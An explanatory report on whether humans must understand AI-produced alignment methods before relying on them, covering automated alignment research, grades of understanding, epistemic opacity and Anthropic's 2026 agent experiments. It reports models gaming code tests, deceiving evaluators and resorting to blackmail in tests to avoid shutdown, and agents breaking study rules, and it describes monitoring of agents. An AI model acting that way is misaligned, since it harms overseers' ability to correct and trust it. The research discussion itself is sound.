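# Whether humans must understand AI-produced alignment solutions before relying on them

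## What is an AI-produced alignment solution, and why might no one understand it?

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. For most of the field's history, people did all of this research. In 2025 and 2026, AI systems took on a growing share of it, writing research code, running experiments and, in a few trials, coming up with the methods as well. This raises a practical question that alignment researchers could once leave aside. If an AI finds a way to make other AI systems behave as intended, must people understand how the method works before they rely on it, or is it enough that it passes strong checks?

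Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, go through two main stages of training. In the first, called pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The resulting base model knows a great deal but has not practiced giving useful answers. In the second stage, developers show the model examples of good answers, or let it attempt tasks and reinforce the attempts that score well. The score often comes from a reward model, a second neural network that has learned from people's preferences to grade answers.

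A model learns whatever scores well in training, which may differ from what its developers wanted. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, which makes Claude, gives some examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed the test cases for its own code, OpenAI's o1 deceived at high rates in evaluations, and most models of that period would use blackmail in tests to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's fix for this last kind of harmful behaviour was fairly simple: some example answers, some training prompts and some synthetic data for the reward model. Leike reports that the behaviour fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. People put that fix together, and anyone on the team can read the data.

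Researchers test whether such a remedy works with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Developers who see their score on a benchmark repeatedly can end up with a method that suits that benchmark and little else. A careful researcher therefore also uses a held-out test, which the developer never sees while tuning the method, and checks the method's score on it at the end.

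### What an AI researcher can hand over

An alignment solution is a training method, test, monitor, piece of code or safety argument that is meant to make an AI system behave as intended, or to show that it does. It is AI-produced when it comes from an automated alignment researcher, an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments with little human direction. People may still have chosen the problem.

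| What the AI hands over | Example | Relying on it means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training method | A recipe of data and training steps that makes a model less likely to deceive users | Training the model that goes to the public with that recipe |
| Evaluation | A set of staged situations in which a model could lie or sabotage its task, with a scoring rule | Treating a good score as grounds for release |
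| Monitor | A second model that reads an agent's actions and flags suspicious ones | Letting the agent work with no person watching |
| Code | Software that keeps an agent off the open internet | Giving a possibly unsafe agent real work behind it |
| Proof | A formal proof that this software never lets a forbidden connection through | Dropping the other guards against that failure |
| Safety argument | A document that reasons from many test results to the conclusion that a model is safe | Deploying the model on the strength of that conclusion |

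Relying on a solution means letting something depend on it that would go wrong if the solution failed. A laboratory that tries a new training method on a small model in a closed environment is only experimenting. It starts to rely on the method when it uses the method on a model for release and, as a result, removes another safeguard or gives the model more freedom. Reliance is a matter of degree. For example, a monitor that misses things does limited harm if a person also reads the logs.

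AI agents have already produced training methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on one failure at a time, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the target model for about half an hour on a single processor, and then tried to improve the model's scores on publicly available safety benchmarks.

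The clearest illustration of a safety argument so far comes from people. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will judge four claims about OpenAI's models, which Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The claims are that training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that the models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence, and someone then has to decide how much the four show together. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls the result of that last step an overall safety assessment. In that paper, it is an estimate of the probability that a model is not scheming,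 where scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

### The plan to automate alignment research

In 2022, before AI systems could do this work, Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, suggested that researchers build a "minimal viable product" before trying to solve alignment completely. He meant an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. He argued that machines work faster than people and can try many ideas at once, and that judging an idea is often easier than having it, so people could review a vast number of machine-made proposals and keep the best. Much of the present dispute is about whether judging really is easier. Leike anticipated this doubt and argued that if people could not tell a good alignment proposal from a bad one, even with AI help, they could not make progress with proposals from human researchers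 either.

A year later OpenAI made the idea company policy. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), by Leike and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, announced a new team with 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date. Its goal was to solve, within four years, the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The team would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it at enormous scale. To align the first such researcher, OpenAI would train it using other AI systems that help judge work too hard for people to judge alone, an approach called scalable oversight. It would then search automatically for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the model. Finally, it would train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to see whether its techniques caught them.

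No step of that plan required people to understand what the automated researcher would later discover. A footnote defined success as evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. This leaves open whether people must understand the solution, since a community can accept a result because it follows the reasoning or because it trusts the tests. Leike discussed the plan at length that month on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, in the episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). By September 2024 he had left for Anthropic, and a TIME profile copied on the Longterm Wiki reports his complaint that OpenAI had not given his team the computing power it needed.

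The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) has since made a more urgent and more careful case for automation in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He starts from a race between two feedback loops, one in AI capabilities and one in safety. If AI labour massively speeds up the development of more powerful AI while safety work depends on a few slow humans, the humans will probably run out of time. He also distinguishes Leike's milestone from "hand-off", the point at which people no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring the safety or quality of the research. A laboratory could have AI researchers as good as the best human ones and still check their work. It could even let a fully automated process run and step in only when someone spots a problem, although this is of little use unless people can spot problems.

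Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, describe the plan as a chain in which each AI model helps align the next. Many copies of today's model, Agent N, work with human researchers to study how to align its successor, Agent N+1, and produce an overall safety assessment of it. If the assessment is good enough, the laboratory deploys Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. The plan requires the first agent to be honest, and its supporters hope that each increase in capability will be small enough for the current agent to manage. If an agent wrongly passed its assessment, the error would affect later assessments because that agent would help assess its successor.

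Bowkis and colleagues also describe how the human role shrinks. At first, people set the targets and compile the safety assessments, while agents run experiments and search for bad behaviour. Later, the agents invent new research approaches and measures of success, and increasingly write the assessments too. People are left in roughly the position of a funding body reviewing the results of a grant.

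By that description, the laboratories were still in the early stage in late 2026, though well into it. According to Leike's January essay, Claude was writing almost all research code on his side of Anthropic, doing most of the transcript reading, and running audits in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff rather than lose these tools. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in its own account that September that people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and that more than half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

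OpenAI's leadership does not expect this to last. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay the same day, *An Alien Mind* (2026), whose first section is titled "Intellect we don't fully understand". According to Mowshowitz's summary, *An Alien Mind: Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* (2026), Pachocki expects recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive the development of better AI systems, within a few years. Pachocki also wrote that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, in a passage quoted in Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail humans*.

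### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

How far people can trust the output of an automated researcher depends a lot on the kind of task. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing code that runs a given experiment, have a clear test of success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks need a judgement that reasonable experts may dispute, such as what a set of results implies for a model nobody has built yet.

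Anthropic chose a crisp task on purpose for the study in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The task was weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model acts as teacher to a stronger one. It stands in for the day when people must supervise systems smarter than themselves. Anthropic measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

(score of the strong model after the weak teaching − score of the weak teacher) ÷ (best score the strong model could reach − score of the weak teacher)

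A value of 0 means that the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means that it did as well as it possibly could. Agents built on Claude could work to raise this value without relying on anyone's judgment, and they brought it close to 1 on the original task. Anthropic added that most alignment problems are far less clear-cut.

Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. People find it hard to write down a rule for recognising a bus in a photograph, but they can check the answer at a glance. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks that are also hard to supervise, where human judgement goes wrong in a systematic way. They think alignment has more of these than ordinary AI development does. Developers can make a model more capable by training it, running a benchmark and trying again. But they cannot release a powerful model to find out whether it would do something catastrophic, so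 they have to rely on indirect evidence such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and readings of a model's internal activity. Deciding what this evidence shows is a fuzzy task. Even tasks that seem well defined involve such decisions. For example, an agent that searches for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript.

Leike concedes that automated alignment research is itself a hard fuzzy task, and that Anthropic made little progress on such tasks in 2025 despite considerable effort. He thinks researchers can avoid much of the problem because several areas of alignment now have usable metrics, such as the performance gap. Carlsmith is similarly hopeful about research that experiments or formal mathematics can check, but much less hopeful about what he calls conceptual research, where people can only think an argument over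 and decide whether they believe it.

A person can accept a solution to a crisp task based on its score, without knowing how it works. Fuzzy tasks have no such score, so the judge has to understand at least part of the solution to evaluate it.

### Why a solution can be opaque

A solution is opaque when no person can follow its workings well enough to say why it succeeds or when it will fail. One cause is size. Anthropic raises the case of models that write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to parse. Mathematics already has an example in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude and announced in November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reported that the proof runs to about 17 million lines of code for a proof-checking program. The mathematician James Maynard remarked in IBTimes Australia's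 *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human yet fully understands it. A person could read any one line of such work but would struggle to keep track of the whole. Safety arguments can also grow too large to follow, and a reviewer who has read ten reassuring papers may still miss that all ten rest on the same assumption.

A short solution can also be opaque if it depends on concepts that people do not have. Suppose an automated researcher writes a one-page recipe that recommends changing a model's training whenever a certain quantity, computed from the model's internal activity, rises above a threshold. Experiments confirm that models trained this way deceive less, but the quantity doesn't match any concept researchers have a name for, and nobody can explain why it should track deception. Bowkis and colleagues expect that solutions for very advanced AI may involve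 such concepts, or rules of thumb that an AI has learned from patterns in vast amounts of data and that no human has ever needed.

The remaining cause is that many solutions contain learned parts that nobody designed. A neural network's behaviour comes from an enormous set of numbers that training adjusts automatically. Its developers choose the data and the training procedure, but they do not write the rules the network ends up following. Even a simple-looking solution can easily include such parts, as Anthropic's audits do. Researchers give one language model a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and it tries to draw bad behaviour out of the model under test. Another model then reads the transcript and grades it. This arrangement is simple, but it is much harder to say why the grader marked one transcript as worse than another. Leike calls this very imperfect method the best alignment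 measure Anthropic has. People designed the audit, so this kind of opacity can arise whether or not an AI came up with the solution.

Several of these causes can affect a single solution, and Anthropic's researchers expect the problem to grow. In their April 2026 study, they could still interpret what the agents had done and why. But they warned that over time the models' ideas "could become much harder to verify", or be corrupted in ways that people would struggle to catch, which "could mean creating an 'alien science.'" They asked for people to inspect both the results and the methods of any automated researcher. Leike writes that alignment is still "on easy mode" because people can read what the models produce. Once they can't, he expects the work to feel like raising a score on a test that they can't look at and don't fully trust. He takes some comfort from the thought that an automated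 researcher of merely human ability will work in his own field, where he and his colleagues can read its output. It is less clear that they could read what its successors produce.

### The two positions

Some hold that people must understand a solution before they rely on it. Tests cover only the situations their designers thought to include, and an alignment failure may first appear after release, when it could be too late to correct. Someone who knows why a solution works can say where it is likely to fail.

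Others hold that strong checks are enough: held-out tests, machine-checked proofs, determined attempts to break the method, and monitoring once it is in use. Understanding takes time, and people can mistake a persuasive explanation for a correct one. If alignment research has to wait for human understanding while AI development speeds up, laboratories may release powerful models without the best protections AI could have found.

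## What would it mean to understand one?

A researcher who says she understands a new training method may mean that she could run it again, that she has read all its code, or that she knows why it works. A rule that people must understand a solution before they rely on it could require any of these, and they differ a lot in the effort they take and the mistakes they would catch.

Even in mathematics, "understanding" can mean different things. William Thurston's *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) lists seven ways mathematicians think about the derivative. One is the slope of a tangent line, another is the speed of a moving object at an instant, and a third is the set of rules that turn xⁿ into nxⁿ⁻¹. A student can apply the rules correctly without knowing that they have anything to do with slopes.

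### Six grades

The scale below, devised for this report, sorts what a person might know about an alignment solution by what that knowledge lets them do.

| Grade | What a person can do | Errors it exposes | Errors it leaves hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0: test results only | Compare the solution with others by score | Failure in the situations the test includes | Failure anywhere else, or a test that measures the wrong thing |
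| 1: the claim and its assumptions | Say what the solution should achieve, and under which conditions | Use outside those conditions | A false claim, or an assumption nobody wrote down |
| 2: the recipe | Carry the solution out again, on another model or with a part removed | Results that do not repeat | Mistakes in the recipe, which every repetition copies |
| 3: each step checked | Confirm that every part does what the recipe states | Bugs, wrong labels, test questions in the training data | Sound parts that succeed together for a bad reason |
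| 4: the reason it works | Predict where it will fail and what a change will do | Success that rests on a coincidence | Slips in the details |
| 5: the ability to repair it without the AI | Diagnose a failure and fix it | Faults that appear when conditions change | Faults that have not yet shown themselves |

### One method at every grade

Suppose that an automated alignment researcher hands over a method for making coding agents report their own failures. The method and all its numbers are invented. Its data set has 2,400 examples, each with the log of a coding task that failed and two reports on it, an accurate one and one that hides the failure. Its loss function, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

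loss = −log(a ÷ (a + f)) + λ × D

Here a is the probability that the model would write the accurate report and f the probability that it would write the false one. The first term is about 0.69 if the two are equally likely and about 0.11 if the accurate report is nine times as likely as the false one. D measures how far the model's answers to ordinary questions have drifted from those it gave before training, and λ sets how heavily to penalize that drift. Training runs for 600 steps of 16 examples each, or four passes through the data. λ is zero during the first pass and 0.5 from then on.

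On a held-out test of 500 failed tasks, the share of reports that leave out the failure drops from 18% to 2%. A manager at grade 0 knows only these two percentages. She can prefer the method to a rival that reaches 6%, but she doesn't know that all 500 tasks were failures.

At grade 1 she also knows what the method is claimed to do, though she still takes the claim on trust. The claim is that the method makes an agent less likely to omit a failure that the task log records. If a colleague wants to use the method on an agent that writes literature reviews, she can object that such work leaves no log.

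An engineer at grade 2 has the loss function, the data and the schedule. He trains a second model with them and gets 3%. He then tries λ = 0.5 from the first step and gets only 11%, so he knows the unusual first pass matters but not why. If 60 of the test tasks had accidentally been included in the training data, his rerun would give the same misleadingly good score, because it uses the same data.

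Grade 3 would expose that. Reading the 2,400 examples at three minutes each takes 120 hours, or three working weeks, and somebody must also read the code. The readers find the 60 test tasks and another 45 examples with the labels "accurate" and "false" swapped. After they correct both mistakes and retrain, the score settles at 4% and every part does what the recipe states.

There are still two explanations of that 4%. The training may have taught the model to look for errors in the log and report what it finds. But accurate reports in the data tend to be longer, since describing a failure takes words, so the model may instead have learned to write long, cautious reports that list everything that could have gone wrong. Such a list will usually include what did go wrong. Each example is correct under either explanation, so checking the steps can't show which one is true. A person at grade 4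 knows which is true, and can therefore predict what the model will do when a task succeeded, or when it failed in a way too unusual for such a list to include.

A year later the laboratory trains a larger model with the same recipe, and 9% of its reports leave out the failure. The AI that devised the method is no longer available, or the staff no longer trust it. Someone at grade 5 works out that the larger model changes more at every step. By the time the drift penalty starts, after 150 steps, the model has moved so far that the penalty undoes much of what it learned about reports. The fix is to shorten the first phase to 50 steps. Knowing the reason helps a great deal, but the person also needs the data, the computing power and some practice at training models.

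### Opacity and transparency

Philosophers of science took up a version of this problem when researchers came to depend on computer simulations. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that affect whether the result is justified. The process is essentially opaque if the person could never know them all, given their nature. Epistemic opacity can therefore differ between people and change over time, so the reporting method could be opaque to the whole laboratory in March and to only half of it by June.

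Requiring understanding in the strong sense would be too strict a safety rule. Humphreys holds that no human can examine and justify every element of the computation behind a simulation, and the same is plainly true of training a neural network. A ban on essentially opaque methods would therefore forbid all of modern AI and climate modelling, whether humans or AIs invented the methods. A usable rule has to distinguish more opaque methods from less opaque ones, and San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, defends the idea that opacity comes in degrees.

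There are also different kinds of understanding. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes knowing which algorithm a program carries out (functional transparency), how the code carries it out (structural transparency), and what happened when the program ran on particular data and a particular machine (run transparency). A person can have any of these without the others. In the reporting method, the loss formula and the schedule are part of the algorithm, but only someone who looked at the data in the actual run would find the 45 swapped labels. Creel also gives the example of telescopes carried by balloons, where cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the measurements. Nobody would find that fault by reading the program. Grade 3 therefore has to include understanding the run as well as the code.

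Another of her cases supports relying on checks. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey computed the same model with two standard cosmology packages. The results disagreed, which led them to previously unknown coding errors. Comparing two independent programs was enough to show that something was wrong, although people then had to read code to find out what.

Creel also explains why grade 3 does not automatically lead to grade 4. A patient person could trace every neuron's response to an image in a small neural network and correctly predict how the network will classify it, but still not know why the network gets it right or how much each neuron contributed. She adds that a machine learning system contains at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one the system learns. The two explanations of the 4% differ only about what the model learned, not about the loss function,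 the data or the schedule. So grade 4 requires some account of the learned algorithm, though people could get one from experiments on the model's behaviour without reading its neurons. If the recipe had used a reward model to score the reports, grade 4 would also require an account of the algorithm that model learned.

Henk de Regt's theory of scientific understanding offers a test of whether a person has reached grade 4. In its latest version, which de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues (2026) set out in *Scientific understanding across disciplines*, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. Whether they can depends on their skills and background as well as on the theory. A laboratory could test its own staff in a similar way. It would write down ten changes to the recipe, ask people which of them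 will make the agent hide more failures, and only then run the experiments. People who do much better than guessing understand something about the method that isn't in its scores alone.

De Regt and colleagues describe the test as a sufficient but not a necessary condition, and they think it is useful mainly where theories are quantitative, which most alignment theories are not. An experienced engineer might also pass it by intuition, without being able to explain the predictions, and if that engineer left, the laboratory might be unable to make them. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* treats the range of a person's correct predictions as a rough measure of understanding, but holds that science also requires the ability to explain.

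### How the grades come apart

People don't always move through grades 0 to 5 in order. Someone can check that each line of a long proof follows from the lines before it without knowing why the argument takes the route it does or whether it would still work if the theorem changed slightly. That person has reached grade 3 but has none of the understanding that grade 4 describes.

Conversely, experts can understand the main ideas of a proof and still miss an error of the kind that grade 3 is meant to find. Thurston thought that people are usually poor at checking the formal correctness of proofs but quite good at sensing where an argument may be weak. His example was Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts came to believe because of its main ideas, long before anyone could check the details. They were right about the theorem, but the proof Wiles announced in 1993 contained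 a serious gap, which he and Richard Taylor closed the following year.

Thurston had a personal stake in this question, because he was answering Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who wanted a clearer line between speculation and proof in mathematics. As *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) recounts, they had used his geometrization theorem as a bad example, a "grand insight" whose proof he never fully published. In their reply, *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn pointed out that understanding comes on many levels, and that a mathematician of Thurston's extraordinary ability should be careful about generalising from what satisfies him. The same caution applies in alignment, where a brilliant researcher's sense that she sees why a method works is some evidence, but stronger evidence if someone else has also read the 2,400 examples.

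Engineers can also repair a fault without knowing why the repair works. Creel discusses kludges, local fixes that programmers add to climate models without theoretical justification because they make the model run. An engineer could similarly bring the 9% back down by trying thirty schedules and keeping the best. This counts as grade 5 for that one fault, but it gives him little help with the next one, and each such fix makes the method harder to understand.

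People can also wrongly think they have reached grade 4, especially after reading a well-written explanation. Tao (2026) notes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that human authors leave traces of difficulty in a proof, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, that show readers where to slow down. AI polishing can remove these traces, making the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. An automated researcher's account of its own training method could hide its hard steps in the same way. Predictions written down before an experiment are a better sign of understanding than the feeling that a text was clear.

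### Who has to understand?

So far a single person has held each grade of understanding. That is realistic for the reporting method, since one engineer could read the data in three weeks, but not for much of modern science. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, collecting the data took about 50 more, and analysing roughly a third of the data took another 60. Many of the authors would not know how a given number in the paper was produced, and none of them could have made the theoretical revisions that the result might require.

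To examine whether anybody knows what the paper reports, Hardwig describes a chain of people. A knows one fact and B knows another. C relies on A's word, and D combines what B and C know to reach the conclusion. E believes the conclusion because D does. If this is the only way to reach it, then either E can know it "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it, or only the group knows it, and its members may say "we know" but not "I know". Denying that anyone knows it would mean giving up most of science.

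An alignment team can divide grade 3 in the same way, with one member reading the code and four others taking 600 examples each. Grade 4 is harder to divide. Suppose the readers notice that accurate reports average 180 words and false ones 70, while the person who wrote the code knows that nothing in the loss corrects for length. Neither fact looks alarming alone, and only someone who knows both will suspect that the training rewards long reports. The physicists dealt with this problem by having a few of them draft the paper, then meeting as a team to argue over the data analysis. A team whose members each understand part of an explanation needs such meetings and at least one person who can follow how the parts connect.

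Humphreys compares divided work of this kind with computation and concludes that the opacity of computation has very different sources. In a team, someone understands each part of the process, and the others can question that person, whereas an opaque computation has parts that nobody understands. Hardwig's chain, too, must end with somebody who has the evidence. If the last link is the AI that invented the method, no group of people understands it, and we can only trust the AI.

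A stricter rule would require that any competent outsider could come to understand the solution. One reason is that the team may want to accept it. Hardwig allows a layman to refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome, but he thinks bias matters less among equals, who can test the argument and discover the bias. A laboratory about to release a model has such an interest, and outsiders with the same training are best placed to detect any bias that results.

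Making work understandable to outsiders takes a lot of effort, and publishing it is not enough. As a young man, Thurston proved a series of important theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and published the main ones in respectable papers. Within a couple of years, other mathematicians were leaving the field. He blamed this partly on papers that assumed a background few readers shared. When he turned to three-dimensional spaces, he sent informal notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, but seminars still reported spending three weeks on the details of a single section. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain some parts of a proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture first. The reverse was true for other parts. So a rule about competent outsiders has to specify which outsiders it means and how long they may take.

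The most demanding standard is that each person who accepts a result must personally understand it. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman comes close to this in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), prompted by the 722 papers of AI-written mathematics that OpenAI released that October. He believes claims that the proof-checking program Lean has verified, but he calls this basically an appeal to authority and says he does not know that such a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. That is a reasonable ambition for a mathematician choosing what to study, but Hardwig would answer that anyone who applied it to everything would have fewer well-founded beliefs, because nobody lives long enough to check them all. The official who signs off a model's release is in the position of E, and should be able to name the people further up the chain and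 say which grade each of them has reached.

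## How well do people understand the alignment methods AI has found so far?

In 2026, Anthropic published two experiments with enough detail about its agents' methods for an outsider to judge in this way how much anyone knows about them. In the April experiment, agents worked on one measurable problem, and in the August experiment they worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

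*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes in full the April experiment, which studied weak-to-strong supervision. The teacher was a chat model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and the student was a base model with four billion. The main task was to pick which of two answers to a question people prefer. The teacher labelled the training examples, sometimes wrongly, and the student learned from those labels.

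In an invented example, the teacher picks the right answer 60% of the time, and the student would reach 80% if it trained on correct labels. If the student reaches 79.4% with the teacher's labels, its performance gap recovered is (79.4 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.97. If it reaches 64.6%, the score is 0.23. These two scores are the study's main results. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 for each of their 800 hours of work.

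Each agent had an isolated workspace and a deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. The agents then chose their own ideas and experiments, and shared findings and code. The researchers removed the correct labels from the workspaces, so an agent had to send its student's predictions to a remote server to get a score.

The agents could ask for a score as often as they liked, so the 0.97 partly reflects trial and error on the test. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had in effect become a validation set, which is data used to tune a method. As a fairer check, they tried two methods on mathematics and coding problems, where they could adjust the settings but not the method. According to Anthropic's summary, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still double the human baseline. The second scored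 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. It raised the score on a held-out test by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical post, it had scored 0.78 on the original task. The method that scored 0.97 apparently had no trial at that scale.

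### What the agents came up with

Wen and colleagues describe five of the methods, which scored between 0.62 and 0.93. One of the simplest, which scored 0.68, trains the student for two passes on the half of the examples that the teacher is most confident about, then for three passes on all the data at half the learning rate. Most engineers could guess from this description why the method works. The student learns reliable patterns first, and the lower learning rate keeps it from unlearning them when it trains on the noisier labels.

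Before any training, the method applied to Sonnet 4 collects the student's own judgment of each pair of answers, using several wordings and both answer orders. It then estimates how likely the teacher's label is to be wrong for each example, based on the teacher's confidence, the consistency of the student's judgment across wordings, and whether the two agree. It combines the two judgments into a corrected label using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The student trains on the corrected labels, and the method repeats the correction twice with the improved student.

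The 0.93 method is harder to follow. It searches the student's internal activity for a direction that separates better answers from worse ones, without using any labels. This direction could point towards the worse answers, so the method chooses the orientation that agrees with the teacher on most examples. It trains the student mainly on examples where this internal signal and the teacher agree. Then it makes small random changes to the student's weights and moves towards the changes that make the student's judgements more confident, and more consistent when the two answers swap places. It repeats this from 16 random starting points and combines the results, leaving out the extremes.

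People have clearly reached grade 2 with these methods, since the post gives pseudocode for all five and Anthropic has released code for the project. Grade 3 also seems achievable. Wen and colleagues report that they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them. The methods' complexity also rose with their scores early on and then levelled off, partly because the agents removed parts one at a time to see whether they mattered.

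Grade 4 varies from method to method. In the 0.93 method, the last stage rewards a student for being confident and consistent. A student that always preferred the longer answer would also earn that reward, so the stage's success presumably depends on the earlier stages leaving the student with mostly sound judgement. This is a guess, but an experimenter could test it by running the last stage on a student with a known bias.

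Another method, which scored 0.75, keeps only the half of the examples whose labels best fit the way the student internally groups the data. It also favours examples on which the teacher is moderately unsure, ideally giving one answer a probability of about 89%. According to a comment in the pseudocode, very confident labels may reflect shortcuts and very uncertain ones are noise. This justifies favouring moderate confidence but doesn't explain the choice of 89%. Wen and colleagues call the method "alien", although each of its steps is ordinary.

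### Would understanding have predicted the failures?

The second method failed on code because it relies heavily on the student's preferences between answers before training, which were much weaker on code than on mathematics. Anyone who knew of this dependence could have measured those preferences first and predicted trouble. The same goes for Sonnet 4, whose initial preferences were too weak to correct the teacher's labels. Checking them on the production data would have taken much less compute than a training run.

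Wen and colleagues offer both explanations in hindsight, and they admit that the agents succeeded in many directions where the researchers had expected failure. For the Sonnet 4 result, they suspect that they asked for the model's opinion too crudely, by making it choose A or B in a single token, and that letting it reason first might have worked. Until someone tries that, nobody knows whether the method or the way of asking caused the failure. The explanation for the second method also doesn't account for the best method losing half its score on code.

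For code, an ordinary test gave the same warning without anyone needing to understand the method. A training run on models this small takes less than two hours, so trying the method on new data is about as easy as thinking hard about it. Understanding the method would have saved more on Sonnet 4, where training costs much more.

### Ten kinds of misbehaviour

Chen and colleagues gave their agents a problem closer to what developers face before a release. The ten failures were sycophancy, jailbreaks (harmful requests in a disguise that gets past a model's refusals), prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model processes), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, the team chose an open model with two to seven billion parameters that still had plenty of room to improve. The work then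 went as follows:

1. Four AI "librarians" survey the research literature and write a shared guide to existing methods.
2. Five Claude agents read the guide and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, and each ranks a few candidate methods.
3. Each agent writes up its first choice as a "mini-paper".
4. AI monitors check the mini-paper and the code.
5. The agent trains the target model.
6. A separate evaluator scores the trained model, and the result goes to the leaderboard and a shared forum.
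7. The agent starts again in a fresh session, with a file of notes on what it has tried. It stops after 48 hours or when its scores level off.

The score measures how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closes on each of three to five benchmarks, and combines these shares with a geometric mean. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 40%, though the ordinary average is 57%. A method that makes no progress on one of the benchmarks scores zero. This matters because an agent can easily find a trick that suits one test. When the team let agents optimise for a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap there, but 2.0% on one related benchmark, and it widened the gap by 11.9% on another.

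The study keeps people informed mainly through the mini-paper, which the agent writes before training, so it contains no results. It gives the motivation, at least five related works, the loss function as an equation, the data and the training settings. The system then locks the text and publishes it with the score, which prevents an agent from inventing a rationale to fit the outcome. One monitor reads the code to check that the method uses no benchmark data and copies nothing from a stronger model. Another compares the mini-paper with the code and rejects the method if the two differ materially or if the text omits something a reader would need to repeat the run. Any change to the code requires a new approval. After the runs, the team excluded the 2.4% of the 1,601 methods in which it had found rule-breaking.

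According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The agents' methods also improved results for almost every failure in audits with Petri, an automated tool that scores the worst behaviour in each conversation.

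The methods reduced general ability more than the phrase "passed the capability check" suggests. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The methods still passed because the check used 200 prompts, which is only enough to detect drops larger than about 11 to 13 points, as Chen and colleagues explain in an appendix. They first titled the paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but later dropped "reliably" and limited the title's claim to well-characterized failures.

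For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents' winning methods closed 85% of the gap on average, and the human proposals 20%. But those averages compare the agents' best methods with all the human proposals, and Anthropic also reports that Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one. The people couldn't see a score and try again, whereas each agent result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore decline to treat this as a direct contest. They add that researchers at leading laboratories, with more time and resources, might have done better.

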